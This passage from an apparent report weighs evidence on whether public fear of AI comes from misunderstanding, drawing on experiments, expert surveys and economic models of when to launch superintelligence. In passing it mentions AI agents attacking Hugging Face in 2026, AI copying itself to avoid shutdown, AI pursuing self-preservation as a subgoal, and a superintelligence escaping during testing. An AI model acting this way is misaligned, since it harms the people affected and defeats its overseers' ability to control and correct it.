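If about half of people are worried, that is a fall of roughly three percentage points. A trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So the teaching trials can't rule out that ignorance causes some fear. But even if it does, the industry shouldn't expect one lesson to change many minds.

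### Hoes and Gilardi's test of warnings

Some critics say that talk of existential risk distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ between groups only in content.

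This table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk on people's ratings:

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
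| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if all of them were false.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 was larger and didn't reproduce it. Its reported *p*-value implies that the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals. It adds that warnings could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention, which an experiment on newspaper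 readers can't test.

Huang and Trump say that insiders' warnings have misled the public, and these experiments partially support them. Reading just a few headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people who read no headlines already thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, so fear of extinction doesn't seem to be the main source of worry. Huang could reply that the control group had already heard a year of public warnings by 2024, and that insiders had warned about jobs as well as extinction. The experiments also can't show that a warning is misleading, because an accurate one would raise people's ratings too.

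Campaigners have found that talking about extinction is a poor way to persuade people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers were testing an argument they had already made, but they take extinction seriously, so they had some reason to hope for a different result. They ran the test before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, an event that may have made losing control of AI seem less abstract.

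### An hour on extinction at Harvard

Longer warnings may affect people differently than headlines do. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience estimated, both before and after the event, the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

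Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

A supporter of the misunderstanding claim could say that the people who knew least were the easiest to frighten. Someone else could say that people grew more worried as they learned more, and that the experts hardly changed their estimates because they already knew the arguments. The survey can't show which reading is right, because it had no comparison group, one of its authors was the speaker, and people who choose to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Before the talk, though, familiarity with the subject was not significantly linked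 to people's estimates, which doesn't fit the idea that ignorance was causing their fear.

Wilson, who favours more public outreach about AI, ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately more or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. The study had no comparison group, so it is also weak evidence.

### Arguments for speed and for restraint

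Good news about AI can also change people's views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. This is some evidence that the industry could reduce resistance by explaining itself better. Doing so would also correct a misunderstanding only if the industry's messages were more accurate than people's earlier beliefs.

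In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI described as social progress supported it more than people who read about it described as a Pandora's box. Pictures made no difference, even pictures of menacing robots from films. Huang often blames science fiction for people's fears, but at least in this experiment, reminding people of it didn't change their support for AI.

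Hearing that scientists agree may also reassure people. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI that serves a social good. Nobody could honestly use the same method to build support for superintelligence, because scientists have no such consensus in favor of it.

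There is less evidence on how people weigh a slowdown against rivalry with China. In an older experiment, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers randomly gave people different arguments about an arms race between the two countries. They concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. Polls that leave out these trade-offs can seem to contradict each other. Most of the 2,000 people in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* thought it important for America to lead, yet TIME reported before the 2024 election that 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development. Many people presumably want both, and they didn't have to choose between them in either poll.

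*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, made people choose between policies, though it wasn't a randomised trial. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose to ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. 57% preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose the ban when the alternative came with safety rules and protections for workers.

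Support for banning data centres fell by about a third without anyone learning how AI works. Amodei's explanation, that people distrust those in charge, fits this result better than a lack of knowledge does. But the institute described the safety rules in attractive terms, and voters didn't have to judge whether a real government would enforce them.

### Deliberative forums

A deliberative poll gives people much more time to think. The organisers recruit and survey a roughly representative group, give them briefing papers with arguments on both sides, and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. The organisers then survey everyone again.

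In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum of this kind on how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people in four countries took part over a weekend, while 1,108 others only answered the surveys. Among the participants, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country:

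| Country | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |

This may be the best experimental evidence for the misunderstanding claim. Participants became more positive about AI even though they also learned more about one of its faults. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points.

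Still, the rise was under five points everywhere except Spain. The comparison with people who didn't attend is also less reliable than in a fully randomised trial, because only 39% of those invited took part, and they were probably keener than the rest. Participants discussed matters such as offensive jokes and romantic relationships with chatbots, not how fast companies should build frontier AI.

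Later forums haven't filled that gap. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025, with Meta and Microsoft among the industry partners. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were open to it with safeguards such as user approval before an agent completed an action. In October 2025, 202 Americans took part in the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that are far less capable than a superintelligence would be and that help make decisions about matters such as housing and health care.

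### The difficulty of choosing neutral information

People at both the Harvard talk and Meta's forum heard more than one side, but the talk left its audience more afraid, while the forum left its participants more positive. The most likely reason is that the talk was about extinction and the forum was about chatbots. A trial's organisers can therefore influence its result by choosing the subject, even if they treat it fairly.

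Choosing facts about a single subject is hard too. A teacher could explain that a language model learns by predicting text, which might calm people, and that developers don't write the model's goals, which might alarm them. Leaving out either fact would bias the lesson.

The treatments are also very short compared with the years people spend hearing about AI. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people in the same survey that showed them the headlines, and Kestin and Soares questioned them at the event. Effects measured so soon may fade within days. They could also build up if people hear the same message every week, in which case measuring after a single exposure would understate them. Most of these studies also record opinions that people can express without giving anything up.

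Most people who enter a new trial will already have heard about AI's dangers. When the Program for Public Consultation (2025) asked Americans how much they had read or heard about concerns over AI, 65% answered "a lot" or "some", and only 11% had heard nothing. A trial can therefore measure the effect of one more warning, but not what these people would think if they had never heard any.

### A trial that could settle the claim

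A better trial would randomly divide a representative sample of about 20,000 adults into five equal groups. One group would learn how AI works and use it for several weeks. Another would read insiders' warnings, a third would see the industry's best examples of benefits, and a fourth would read reports by independent inspectors of AI companies. The fifth would spend the same amount of time learning about an unrelated subject such as nutrition. People from both sides of the dispute would check the material and remove anything either side could show to be false.

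Every participant would take a test on facts about AI that both sides accept, then report how worried they are and whether they favour pacing, a pause or a ban. They would also divide a small amount of real money between groups campaigning for and against a slowdown. The researchers would repeat all of this six months later.

The test matters most for the charge that insiders have misled the public. A warning has misled people if it makes them believe more false things, but it can worry them without misleading them.

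| What the group receives | If misunderstanding is the main cause of resistance | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons and practice | Better test scores and much less resistance | Better scores, but about as much resistance or more |
| Insiders' warnings | Worse scores and more resistance | No worse scores, whatever happens to resistance |
| Examples of benefits | A large fall in resistance that lasts | A small fall, or one that soon fades |
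| Inspectors' reports | Little change unless they correct a mistake | A fall without any change in scores, if distrust is the cause |

Both sides should also agree beforehand on how large a fall in worry would show that ignorance is its main cause. Suppose the lessons close half the gap in test scores between the average adult and a well-informed one, and the share who are worried falls from 52% to 49%. At that rate, closing the whole gap would lower the share to 46%. Ignorance would then account for 6 of the 52 points, which is a real effect, but it would have to account for more than 26 to be the main cause.

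## Surveys of experts: do those who know AI best fear it least?

If people feared AI mainly because they didn't understand it, experts would fear it least. Experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI's effects on jobs and daily life, but they want regulation about as much as the public does, and many take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

### Jobs and daily life

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions in the second half of 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for at least one of 21 AI conferences.

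| Answer | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the country over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 |
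| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57 | 55 |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56 | about 60 |

The first four rows fit the misunderstanding claim well, but the last four don't fit it at all. Experts know how chatbots make mistakes, yet they worry about those mistakes at least as much as everyone else does.

Even on jobs, experts aren't always less worried than the public. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, was therefore closer to the typical expert's view than to the public's.

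Knowledge is only one possible reason for the experts' optimism. People who like AI are more likely to make a career of it, so some of them were probably hopeful before they became experts. They also stand to gain more from it. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, but the experts are unlikely to hold those jobs themselves.

Experts with similar knowledge also disagree with one another. Of the male experts, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. The overall figure was 56%, so women must have made up only about a quarter of the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' average would have been about 50%, and their lead over the public would still have been about 33 points rather than 39.

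Experts' views also varied by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The academics were about as distrustful as the general public was in Pew's February 2026 poll (59%). This supports Amodei's view that distrust causes much of the resistance to AI, since the academics can hardly have misunderstood the technology.

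A newer comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 42.0% of the public participants expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years. The gap is much smaller than in Pew's survey, but probably not because the public has become more optimistic. The institute recruited its public panel largely from people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and they may be unusually interested in AI. About two-thirds of both groups expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

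So the misunderstanding claim may be partly true of everyday fears, especially the fear that AI will reduce the total number of jobs. But these surveys give no reason to expect that the public would worry less about misinformation or bias, or want less regulation, if it knew as much as the experts.

### Researchers' estimates of extinction

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton puts the chance of AI causing societal collapse at 10–20%. In 2023 Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). LeCun puts the risk below 1%. Their estimates refer to slightly different disasters, but all three know how AI works.

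*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest published survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. When it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. In a separate question about AI that outperforms people at every task, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

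These researchers didn't agree about speed either. About 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. They were less inclined to slow down than the public, but most didn't prefer faster progress. They answered three years ago, before AI agents could do much.

AI Impacts reports that 15% of the people it reached answered its survey. Half of those who answered the main extinction question put the risk at 5% or more. The share of all the researchers who would put it that high could range from about 7.5%, if everyone who didn't respond would have given a lower figure, to about 92.5%, if they would all have given at least 5%. The true share is surely somewhere between these extremes, but the response rate doesn't show where.

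Some people do decide whether to answer a survey based on its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading them because he thought they took the existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the profession's fear. Kestin and Soares' Harvard audience gives an idea of how strong selection can be. Its members' average answer to nearly the same question was 50.5% before the talk began.

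Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is too dangerous to build may stop publishing papers on how to build it, and so leave the group that AI Impacts surveys. The July staff letter has a similar limitation, because nobody knows how many employees read it and refused to sign.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median researcher in that survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

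### The effect of wording

Some of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered a version of the extinction question that gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. But losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

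Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. Respondents to the same survey gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests one reason why similar questions get such different answers. Suppose a die has a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides you haven't seen. If asked how sure you are that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one star. If asked whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Both answers are reasonable. Similarly, a researcher who counts only demonstrated dangers will give a much lower figure than one who counts every danger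 that nobody has ruled out.

Ordinary people are even more sensitive to wording. In research for a forecasting tournament in 2022, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another. A single such figure is therefore almost useless as a measure of what the public believes, though comparing groups that answered the same question can still be informative.

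Researchers can make this kind of mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of members would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been rapid. It first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 25%, whatever they expected AI to do. The institute corrected the report in November 2025 after a reader objected.

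### Experts who do not know safety research

People can know how to build AI without knowing the arguments about its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

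The experts who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field describes one outlook that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an agent that may escape control. Andreessen's comparison with a toaster fits the first outlook, whose holders generally knew less about safety research.

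This is the opposite of what the misunderstanding claim predicts, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, and a few professional safety researchers may account for nearly all of it. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and Field recruited most of them through a fellowship in AI safety. On average they rated the claim that the risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, while everyone else averaged about 3.29. That is a difference of 1.45 standard deviations. Suppose that they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity made no difference within either group. The correlation across the whole sample would still be

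−0.093 × 0.907 × 1.45 × 2 ≈ −0.24.

People who were already worried may have gone into safety research and learned its vocabulary. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't show that the field is right, since astrologers know more astrological terms than sceptics do.

Field thinks some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. This is also a deficit model, in which the sceptics are the ones who need teaching, and it has the same problem as the industry's version. Field randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. The experts' views barely changed, whichever text they read.

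Still, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. An expert can hold both views, believing that the risks are exaggerated but still worth working on.

### Eight weeks of argument

A short text may not be enough to change an expert's mind. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts eight weeks to argue with one another. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

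In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the worried group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, still more than 160 times the sceptics' final estimate. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding those arguments can't be the main reason they disagreed.

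Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, which the worried group was willing to act on.

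The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute is therefore about when any harm would come. This affects how fast they think AI should be developed, because someone who expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably leave it to later generations.

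The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. One of the best tests the two groups found was whether independent evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything that existed in 2023, though it doesn't quite meet that test.

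The project had only 22 participants, too few to represent all forecasters. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the worried group, partly from the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on existential risk. This selection probably made the two sides more extreme than a random sample. That suits a study of why people disagree, but it makes 20% a poor estimate of what experts in general believe.

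### Forecasts of pace and harm

The institute's newest forecasts of AI's long-term pace are from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens by then. To qualify, an AI must beat a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

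The forecast date may well be too late. The experts gave it before the acceleration that Amodei noticed in the summer, and experts have recently underestimated AI's capabilities. In August 2025 Todd, who sits on the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but by September AI had reached 94%. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress more than the experts had, while company heads had slightly overestimated it.

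Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year's AI tests were mostly close, and Todd notes that most people correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. But accuracy on near-term test scores may be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't show which group's estimate of extinction risk to believe.

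The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

For a far worse event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' answers depended on how fast AI advances before 2030:

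| Catastrophe by | Slow progress (%) | Rapid progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2050 | 1 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2 | 10 |

Optimists and pessimists both explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This somewhat supports pacing AI development, but a world where AI advances slowly because it is hard to improve could be safer for reasons that a deliberate slowdown wouldn't reproduce.

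The same panel expects large benefits from rapid AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026). The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. A person can therefore be very hopeful about AI and still think it might kill a billion people.

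The misunderstanding claim is much weaker for catastrophic fears than for everyday ones. On the institute's panel, the public expects slower progress and less harm than the experts do, the opposite of what we should see if insiders had frightened the public into exaggerating AI's power. The public's median date for AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2037, while the experts' was 2030. So most Americans may want AI to slow down even though they underestimate how fast it is advancing.

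## Economic models: the cost of delay against the risk of disaster

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect rapid AI progress to bring longer lives and a greater chance of catastrophe. Someone who agrees with them still has to decide how much danger the benefits are worth. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of that choice, which compare the risk of disaster with the cost of delay (the lives, health and income lost because a beneficial technology arrives later).

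Economic models of when to launch superintelligence give answers ranging from at once to never. Much of the difference comes from whose lives they count and what they assume people would achieve by waiting.

### Counting everyone who could ever live

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the largest possible loss from delay in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that very advanced technology could let an enormous number of people live happily across the reachable part of the universe, and that with each year of delay, some of those lives never happen. To a utilitarian who counts possible people as much as actual ones, this loss is extremely large.

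This sounds like an argument for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay costs a small part of the future, while extinction costs all of it. Suppose the future could last a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then saves a hundredth of it on average, which is worth a delay of

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

He therefore told utilitarians to maximise safety, not pace.

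The calculation assumes that waiting adds no danger of its own. If wars and pandemics had a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, a ten-year delay would lower humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, and safety work would have to raise it by more than that to justify the delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed such dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. So even someone who cares about the whole future shouldn't wait forever, but could reasonably wait for decades.

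### A break-even for people alive today

Many people care more about those living now than about people who might live in a billion years. For them, the main cost of delay is the deaths that happen in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose AI would end most of these deaths, leaving everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. A year's delay then raises the average person's chance of dying by

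0.75 − 0.07 = 0.68 percentage points.

The delay leaves people alive today better off only if it cuts the risk of AI killing everyone by at least about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%.

The required cut in risk is smaller when AI is more dangerous, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the disaster anyway. If the starting risk is *p*, the cut has to be about (1 − *p*) × 0.68 percentage points. The median AI researcher put the risk at 5% in 2023. At that level the cut is 0.65 points, so a year's delay would have to remove about an eighth of the risk. At LeCun's figure of under 1%, it would have to remove more than two-thirds, which seems unlikely. For someone as worried as Yudkowsky, almost any reduction would be enough.

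Andreessen may be right that slowing AI would lead to deaths, but the break-even also depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected rapid progress to save about 1.15 million people from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. If losing those lives were the only harm from a year's delay, the break-even would be about 0.014 points, nearly 50 times lower.

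### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom's later and very different paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counts only people who are now alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He also assumes that, if superintelligence works, medicine could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living another 1,400 years on average.

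If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% is a poor guide to the present dispute, because hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually. His next model is more useful, since it lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. This table gives the best time to wait before launching according to its formula, for different starting risks and different rates of safety progress:

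| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
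| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Caring less about the distant future makes waiting more attractive, because the extra centuries of life that a successful launch could bring then count for less. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, applying a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

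Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In his examples with a 20% starting risk, the best pause at that stage lasts between zero and 1.3 years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also choose how quickly to reach that stage, he would often favor speeding up.

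Amodei similarly says that safety researchers couldn't have done much with a pause in 2023. But in Bostrom's model, all the danger from AI comes at launch, and developers can safely build the system and study it before launching it. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that AI agents can do harm before their developer has decided they are ready. If a superintelligence could escape during testing, hurrying to build one would carry a risk that Bostrom's model leaves out.

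The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Someone who is 90 or gravely ill will probably die during a long delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom therefore thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Yet in Pew's June poll, the oldest Americans were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. They may not expect AI to save them, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren.

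### The effect of a more realistic death rate

Bostrom's waiting times depend heavily on a simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that everyone now alive has the same 2.5% chance of dying every year. The actual figure is 0.75%, because most people are still far from old age. Over five years, about 12% of the present population would die under his assumption, compared with about 4% at the current rate. The simplification matters less over many decades, as people grow old, but it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

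His formula for the best waiting time, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. Take a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Changing only the death rates gives these answers:

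| Yearly danger while waiting | Risk from AI at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as Bostrom assumes | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 0.75%, the current death rate | 6.0% | 11 years |
| 0.1%, an invented risk of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |

The last row is for someone who counts future generations and therefore worries more about human extinction than about individual deaths. It assumes that a successful launch would end the other extinction risks.

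Eleven years is a little too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it has reached 1% by the time of the launch, the best wait is between eight and nine years. That is still more than ten times as long as Bostrom's answer, with the same ethics and the same beliefs about AI. When safety work is fast enough to remove half of the remaining risk each year, correcting his answer raises the wait only from 2.6 years to 4.4.

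A 5% starting risk would still justify launching at once unless safety work removed more than about 12% of the remaining risk each year.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. Other critics have mostly attacked the paper's choice to count only people now alive. One wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that this choice settles the answer in advance. Jan Kulveit objected that even people now alive want more than long and healthy lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end.

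Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole of ethics. He also thinks people's concern for their children is roughly offset by their wish for their parents to live. But this doesn't account for the wish for humanity to continue, which many childless people share. Someone who dies of old age can leave behind a family, a country or a book that people still read, and extinction would destroy all of these.

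Critics also named outcomes missing from the model. AI could leave people alive in permanent servitude, which some would consider worse than death. Researchers could also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that it would then make sense to wait longer, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

These objections all make waiting look better. The paper gives more support to pacing than its slogan suggests, because it implies that even someone who cares nothing for future generations should often accept a delay of months or years if the starting risk is 20% or more and safety work makes decent progress.

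### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from income instead of lifespan. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year but has a chance *d* each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years, *T*, to use it. They then want to maximise

exp(−*dT*) × (*u* + *gT*).

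The first part is the chance of surviving. The second is the value of being alive at the resulting level of consumption, assuming that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility). The *u* is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6, because American estimates of the value of a year of life are about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

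Using AI for slightly longer adds *g* to the second part but puts everything at risk at the rate *d*. The best time to stop is when *d*(*u* + *gT*) = *g*, which gives

*T* = 1/*d* − *u*/*g*.

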